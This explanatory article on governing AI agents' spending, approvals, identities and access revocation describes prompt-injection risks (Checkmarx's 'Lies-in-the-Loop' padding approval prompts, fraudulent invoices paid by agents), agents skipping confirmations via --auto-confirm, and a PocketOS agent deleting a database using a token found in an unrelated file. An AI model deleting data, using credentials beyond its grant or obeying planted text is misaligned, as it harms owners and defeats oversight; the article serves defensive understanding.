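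In February 2026, somebody used a stolen API key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run up $82,314 in charges on Google's Gemini models in two days, according to Maruccia in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their credentials, and the developers said the company had not offered to reduce the bill.

People chose to publicise these cases, so they can't show how often providers give refunds. In these cases the customer gets the bill first and then has to ask for help, and the provider may waive all, some or none of it. This fits AWS's position that users are responsible for what their coding tools create. An owner should therefore assume she will pay for her agent's mistakes, and set a spending limit she could afford to lose in one night.

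Providers have started to check budgets before money is spent. At its conference in December 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches an AI model, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. This should avoid most of the delay in billing, but it covers only AI models and was still in restricted preview. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* also reports new flat-rate hosting plans from $20 a month, with optional limits on extra usage. A flat rate may suit a guesthouse better than a metered plan, because a busy weekend is less likely to force a choice between a large bill and taking the website offline.

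### Stripe Treasury for agents

A card limit roughly caps how much an agent can charge. If the agent can act on the account that holds the owner's money, she could lose the whole balance. She may also be able to dispute a card charge, but she may never recover a payment sent to a stranger's bank account.

Stripe launched Stripe Treasury for agents in October 2026. Stripe Treasury lets a business hold and move money in the same place it accepts payments, and the new version lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude do some of this work through Stripe's MCP server. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, agents could at launch check balances, pay invoices, move money between accounts and convert currencies.

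The business decides which accounts and data the agent can see, whether it can act or only read, and when moving money requires human approval. Stripe said businesses would be able to set spending limits for their agents "in the coming weeks", and that it also planned to let agents create cards. The product therefore launched without spending limits, and a business that let its agent act had to rely on approvals to control how much money the agent moved.

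Invoices need particular care because anyone can send one. An attacker can bill the guesthouse for laundry it never ordered, or send a real supplier's bill with different bank details. If an agent that can make payments accepts the invoice, the money goes to the attacker. An owner who approves the payment has to check the recipient as well as the amount.

Vlad Stan, an early user, is the founder and only employee of Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games. His agent, Stash, already reviews the company's balances, failed payments and refunds every morning and sends him a report. He plans to let it move money between Kubrio's accounts and pay contractors, with his approval for every payment. The morning report needs only read access and probably saves him a good deal of work, at much less risk than the payments.

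By linking her payment account to the booking site, the guesthouse owner may already have granted more access than Stan has. The site has to take deposits, but a key with full permissions could also refund them, so a restricted key matters here. If she takes payments through Stripe, she should also check what her agent's Stripe session can do. Stripe says Projects doesn't affect a customer's payments, but Projects is a plug-in for Stripe's general command-line tool, which agents also use for other Stripe requests.

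Until she has a spending limit she trusts, she can make a crude one with two accounts. She lets the agent pay invoices from an account that holds a few hundred dollars, and keeps the guests' deposits in another account that the agent can't access.

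## Approval, records and ending access

Vlad Stan plans to approve every payment his agent makes, and most people would do the same. But approval happens only before an action. Someone may also need to find out afterwards who did what, and the agent's access has to be withdrawn when the job is over. The guesthouse owner could approve every step of setting up her booking site and still not know, six months later, which program cancelled a booking or which old keys still work.

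### The argument for approval prompts

The claim that human approval makes cloud setup safe depends on four premises:

1. The agent's software asks the user before each consequential action.
2. The prompt shows what the action will really do.
3. The user reads the prompt and understands it.
4. The agent can't go ahead without the user's answer.

If all four conditions hold, the user has knowingly accepted every consequential action. They have to hold every time, because a user who approves even one prompt without reading it can lose a guest list.

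Products don't ask for approval before every action, and they shouldn't. AWS's FinOps Agent, a preview tool that investigates cloud costs, looks up data without asking, according to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*. Only three of its actions affect other systems, all by creating tickets or sending messages, and whether it asks first depends on the action and what started it. This design is reasonable for so few actions, but an agent that sets up a booking site has hundreds, and somebody has to decide in advance which of them need approval.

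Users also turn off approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. A user can do this by accident. According to AWS, the AWS MCP Server has one tool, `call_aws`, that can carry out any of more than 15,000 AWS operations. If the agent's software remembers approvals by tool name, a user who clicks "don't ask again" after the agent looks up a bill also allows it to delete a database without asking.

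When a prompt does appear, it often shows the command but not its consequences. A user who sees `stripe projects remove guest-db` can't tell from the command that the database holds two years of bookings. A prompt before the PocketOS deletion might have shown only a web request containing a volume's ID. Another tool on AWS's server, `run_script`, lets the agent write a short program that makes several AWS calls, so the user would have to read code to know what she is approving.

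An attacker can also tamper with what the user sees. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that it called "Lies-in-the-Loop". Planted text made the agent pad its approval request with so much harmless-looking material that the dangerous command scrolled out of sight.

### Do people read the prompts?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is fine, so even a user who read every prompt carefully would approve most of them. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether users read the prompts. To learn whether they catch bad requests, a researcher would have to plant some and count how many users reject.

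Research on phones and browsers suggests that people heed some security prompts more than others. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates.

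The malware warnings were full-screen messages about a specific danger, and most people would rarely have seen one. Agents' prompts are usually more like the permissions screen. In AWS's demonstration of its MCP server, Claude Code stops to ask whether it may search AWS's documentation. An owner who answers twenty prompts like that gets into the habit of approving them.

Anthropic's experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching the agent instead of approving its actions, which works if mistakes unfold slowly and someone is at the screen. Watching wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds.

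### Prompts that the agent can answer

An agent using Stripe Projects can get past the tool's own prompts with the `--auto-confirm` flag. According to Stripe, another flag, `--no-interactive`, turns off prompts and confirmation dialogs, and commands then fail if they lack required input. It isn't clear whether a missing confirmation counts as missing input, so it's safer to test the flag on an empty database before relying on it to block deletions.

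Stripe has a good reason to offer these flags, because a script that runs at night can't wait for someone to press a key. The application running the agent can also ask the user before it executes any command, and she would then see `--auto-confirm` in the text. This check helps only if she notices the flag and knows what it does. If she has let the agent run every `stripe` command without asking, a command with this flag runs without either prompt.

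An approval prompt is much harder to skip if the provider holds the request until the owner confirms it on another device, as the proposed Agent Authenticator would require for some actions. This would prevent the agent from approving the request itself, though the owner could still approve it without reading it.

Requiring approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety in every case. A prompt can still help if it appears only a few times a month, comes from a system the agent can't access, and describes the loss in plain words, such as "Delete the live guest list (2,140 bookings, no backup)?" Most current prompts don't meet these conditions.

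### Approving a plan

An owner who doesn't want to approve each action could approve a plan. Before opening any accounts, the agent would list what it intends to do:

- **Open accounts** at these four companies, and link the existing payment account.
- **Buy** one named domain, for no more than $20 a year.
- **Spend** no more than $40 a month in total.
- **Delete** nothing outside the development database.

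The owner can read this in a minute. It lists the companies, so she can reject any she doesn't trust, and it shows the costs together, which separate prompts don't. If the domain is taken, the agent has to ask her to approve a change, and she is more likely to read this second request because there are only two.

An agent may not follow the plan its owner approved. Something outside the model has to restrict it to the approved actions, such as spending limits, tokens with narrow permissions or a program that checks each request. Without such controls, the plan only describes what the agent will probably do.

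### Setting rules in advance

A company with hundreds of agents can't read every agent's plan. Marc Brooker, an engineer and vice-president at AWS, told Mint that people should be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". Managers would decide in advance which data agents may use and what limits they must follow, and the agents would work without asking for approval at each step.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, defended the idea at re:Invent in December 2026 by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. The figure is closer to 37%. His calculation assumes that any error ruins the job. That assumption is too strict for most work, because coding agents often make small errors and fix them at the next attempt, but it fits payments and deletions quite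 well.

When a person must approve each action, the chance of a mistaken decision grows with the number of approvals. A person who judges 99% of approval prompts correctly has only about a 13% chance of judging 200 without a mistake.

Some products use another model to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code does this. In the company's own tests, published in March 2026, the checking model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. This check is much better than clicking "allow all", but it isn't enough to protect a production database.

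### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS announced at the same conference, is meant to avoid this kind of miss by having software apply fixed rules. According to ITWeb, Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards, business data and its agents' past actions. The company can also write its own rules in ordinary language. Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical statements and checks the agent's actions against them using automated reasoning, a method of logical proof.

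AWS enforces the rules outside the environment in which the agent runs, so the agent can't bypass them itself, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. This is the most valuable part of the design, because a separate program still enforces the rules even if a planted note gets the model to ignore its instructions.

AWS goes further. In a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), it says that thanks to Greenlight's accuracy, agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". But the proof covers only the mathematical version of a rule, which may not match what its author meant. Suppose the guesthouse owner writes "Never delete guest data without my approval." It is unclear whether cancelling a booking or overwriting a phone number counts as deleting guest data. Greenlight has to settle such questions when it translates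 the rule, and if it gets them wrong, it will perfectly enforce a rule the owner didn't intend.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) similarly points out that "deterministic" describes how AWS enforces a rule, not whether the rule is right. Learning rules from past behaviour is also risky, because if a company's agents have always worked as administrators, a rule that lets them continue may look normal.

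Greenlight is in public preview, and developers can add it to Claude Code, Codex or Kiro. As of 2 December, KBY Technologies had found no price or general availability date. ITWeb reports that several large companies, including Delta Air Lines and Salesforce, are looking to use it. Nobody outside AWS seems to have published a test of it yet.

For the guesthouse owner, a plan plus a token that can't delete anything in production is simpler and probably safer. Rules become worthwhile when a company has more agents than people to watch them.

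### Who did it?

Whichever method the owner uses, something will eventually go wrong, and she'll want to know who did it. Suppose the bookings for August disappear. The database company's log shows that someone deleted them at 02:14 using a valid token belonging to her account.

The log entry would look the same whether the user typed the command, her agent ran it while she slept, or a thief sent it, because a bearer token doesn't identify the program that presents it. The network address doesn't help much either, because the agent often runs on her laptop.

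*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) partly solves the problem of telling an agent's actions from its user's by separating impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the provider can't distinguish the program from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both, so the log can show that an agent deleted the bookings on the owner's behalf. But both the company that issues the token and the provider that receives it must support delegation, and an API key pasted into a file doesn't include this information.

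AWS already publishes usage figures for calls made through its MCP server separately from those for calls people make directly, and its activity log, CloudTrail, records all the API calls. Neither this separation nor the server's access rules work if the agent uses the ordinary command-line tool with its user's credentials.

### Identities for agents

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview that appears to be part of, or closely related to, IAM for Agents, AWS's new system of agent identities. Agents often share one IAM role, so they look alike in the log. In the preview, the AWS service that runs each agent attests to it, and AWS issues an identity based on that attestation. Administrators can use the identity in access policies and find it in CloudTrail.

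Suppose a hotel chain has three agents that share a role, and one of them keeps deleting test databases. The log shows only the role, and blocking the role stops all three. If each agent had its own identity, the administrator could tell which one was deleting the databases and block it without stopping the other two.

The preview supports two AWS services: EKS, which runs software containers, and AgentCore, which runs agents. A coding agent on the guesthouse owner's laptop runs on neither, so no AWS service can confirm its identity. KBY Technologies points out that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows, even when it has this identity.

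Microsoft's Entra Agent ID does the most to make clear who is responsible for an agent. It lists agents in the same directory as a company's employees and lets the company name a human sponsor responsible for each one. Google does more than Microsoft to protect against theft. It can give an agent on its managed service its own identity and tie the agent's tokens to a certificate, which makes a copied token much less useful.

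All three work best inside the cloud that issued the identity, but the booking site depends on four other companies. AWS says its agents can also prove their identity to outside services in a standard format, but each service must choose to accept it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that large companies need to govern agents across several clouds as one environment. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

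Websites are trying something similar with Web Bot Auth, a protocol still in development that lets a site verify which company's agent is visiting. Biometric Update notes that it doesn't establish whether the user authorised a particular action. The owner can use an agent's identity to learn whose agent deleted her August bookings, but to find out why, she needs to have kept the agent's session log.

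### Four ways to end access

Suppose the owner switches to a new email provider and wants to be finished with the old one. She might remove the service, rotate its key, unlink the provider or close the account, but each of these actions leaves something behind.

| Act | What it ends | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the service | The resource at the provider | Old credentials on her laptop, the link, the account |
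| Rotating the key | The old key, once the provider cancels it | The agent's ability to fetch the new key |
| Unlinking the provider | Stripe's authority over the provider account | The resource, its working keys and its bill |
| Closing the account | Everything at that provider, sometimes after a delay | Copies of the data and dead keys elsewhere |

**Removing the service.** `stripe projects remove` deletes the resource at the provider but leaves any credentials the tool has already written to `.env` and to the vault on her laptop. Stripe tells users to delete those by hand or to run `stripe projects env --pull`, which overwrites them with the current set. Any copies in the host's settings or on a freelancer's laptop have to be removed separately.

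A leftover key is harmless if the provider cancels it along with the resource. If the key belongs to the whole account, someone may still be able to use it to send mail in the guesthouse's name. An agent that gets stuck may also find the key and try it, as an agent at PocketOS did with a token it found in an unrelated file.

Another Stripe command with a confusingly similar name, `stripe projects env remove`, only takes a resource out of the current environment. The resource keeps running and incurring charges.

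Rotating a key replaces one that somebody may have copied, but it can fail to lock out the agent. Stripe's tool writes the new key straight into `.env`, so if the owner rotates the key on the machine where her agent works, the agent gets the new key too.

She should therefore end the agent's session and sign that machine out of Stripe before she rotates anything, and use a different machine for the rotation. If a thief already has the key but nothing else, she should rotate it immediately, because speed matters more.

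**Unlinking the provider.** The link stays in force until the owner removes it. Stripe's guide gives no command for doing so, although the tool can create or delete a database with a single command. The owner may have to look for a way to remove the link in Stripe's dashboard or in her account with the provider, where applications approved through OAuth usually appear in a list of connected apps.

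She can also easily forget to unlink, because the site works equally well with the link in place and removing it saves no money. But as long as the link exists, anyone who gets into her Stripe session can create new resources in the old account.

**Closing the account** is the most thorough option and the most dangerous one to do in a hurry. If the owner bought her domain through her hosting account, she could lose the guesthouse's web address when she closes it. She should first export the data, transfer the domain and check the final bill. If Stripe's tool created the account, she may never have logged in to it directly, so she should check that she can before she needs to.

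Whatever she does, she should then try the old key. If the provider still accepts it, the access hasn't ended.

### Access that renews itself

Expiry dates would spare her much of this work, because an expired credential stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. But many products renew access in the background, as AWS's agent login does for up to 90 days, so access can continue long after a short-lived token expires.

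On 29 November 2026, AWS released a public preview of IAM Credential Broker, which supplies agents with credentials for outside services such as Salesforce and Google Cloud. According to @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に* (2026), a user approves access once and AWS renews the tokens automatically, so the agent can finish its task without asking again. The agent receives only short-lived tokens and can use only that user's permissions, which is a clear improvement on storing a permanent key in a file.

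The connection also gives the agent standing access by design. A thief who copies a token has little time to use it before it expires, but the agent's permission can outlast the task if nobody withdraws it. Whoever approves the connection should decide that same day when to review it, because they won't get a reminder when a token expires.

### Finding accounts that nobody reported

The owner can end only the access she knows about. This is a bigger problem for a company, since its employees' agents may have opened accounts that no administrator has seen.

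Within one Stripe account, this is easy. `stripe projects list` shows every project, `status` shows the linked accounts and resources of one project, and `spend` breaks down the charges by provider. A provider that appears in `spend` but in no project anyone recognises is worth investigating. None of these commands covers an employee's personal Stripe account, or a service that an agent set up without Stripe.

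So a company has to combine several incomplete searches:

- **Code:** look for Stripe's `state.json` file in the company's repositories, and for the names of providers that nobody has approved.
- **Email:** look for welcome and verification messages from cloud providers in work mailboxes.
- **Logins:** check which outside applications employees have joined with their work Google or Microsoft accounts.
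- **Money:** check card statements and expense claims, bearing in mind that free plans leave no trace there.
- **Domains:** check whether any of the company's web addresses point to a host it doesn't use.

An account opened with a personal email address on a free plan can bypass a company's approval process and be missing from its records. The company may discover the account only when somebody leaves or something breaks.

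AWS's security service Continuum now helps with part of the search. In December it gained a feature that finds agents running inside an organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), and Inside IT reports that it can also look for them in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But finding a running agent is different from finding the accounts it opened. A coding agent may run for an hour and leave behind a database that stays online for years.

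The backlog is probably growing. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses. The survey doesn't show how many of these belong to agents.

### What a useful record contains

It is much cheaper to write a record when the agent creates something than to reconstruct one later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer. For the guest database, an adequate entry would look like this:

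| Item | Example | Why somebody will need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | The owner, through her Stripe login | To ask whether anyone still uses it |
| Agent | Claude Code, session of 3 December | To find the session log or block the agent |
| Credential | "Database password no. 2", kept in the host's settings | To revoke the right key |
| Resource | `guest-db`, production, with real guests' data | To know what a deletion would destroy |
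| Cost | $19 a month, charged through Stripe | To notice a change and cancel the plan |
| Expiry | Agent's access ends 10 December; review on 1 March | To end access without relying on memory |

The record should hold a label for the credential but never the secret itself, so that nobody can steal the secret from the record. An agent can fill in most of the record but shouldn't be able to change it afterwards. Stripe's `state.json` is a useful list of services but a poor audit log, because it sits in the project folder, where the agent can edit it even though Stripe instructs agents not to.

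Cost is often the first sign of trouble, so it helps to link spending records to the other entries. AWS's FinOps Agent uses CloudTrail to trace a change in spending to the user or role behind it, according to TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026). If the owner and her agent share a role, the trace can't show which of them caused the change. Giving each agent a separate role therefore makes both bills and deletions easier to explain.

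### Will stricter controls drive people away?

These controls can make data less safe, because every prompt, form and review gives people a reason to use something else. If a hotel chain required two signatures before an agent could create a database, an employee with a deadline might open a personal account, connect an agent that doesn't require approval, and upload the guest list. Half the employees in the Okta survey admitted to already using AI tools without approval.

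The objection is strongest against approving each action, which takes the most time and, on the evidence above, catches the least. It is much weaker against records and expiry dates. Logging an agent's requests in CloudTrail doesn't make an employee switch tools, and neither does having to click "keep" to stop a test database from being deleted on Friday.

Companies can also make the approved route the fastest. The hotel chain could give every employee an account with invented guest data, a $20 spending limit and an agent that can create and delete anything in that account without approval. Signatures would be required only when an experiment uses real guest data. Most experiments never reach that stage, so most employees would never have to wait for signatures.

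Some employees will use unapproved agents anyway, and the company's protection then depends on what data they can take with them. If only the live site can access the production password, an unsupervised agent on a personal account can still build a bad website, but it can't use that password to copy guest data into it. This restriction doesn't stop someone who can export the guest list by hand. It also doesn't help the guesthouse owner, who holds every password herself and has nobody to overrule her. If the approval prompts annoy her, she can install a different agent.
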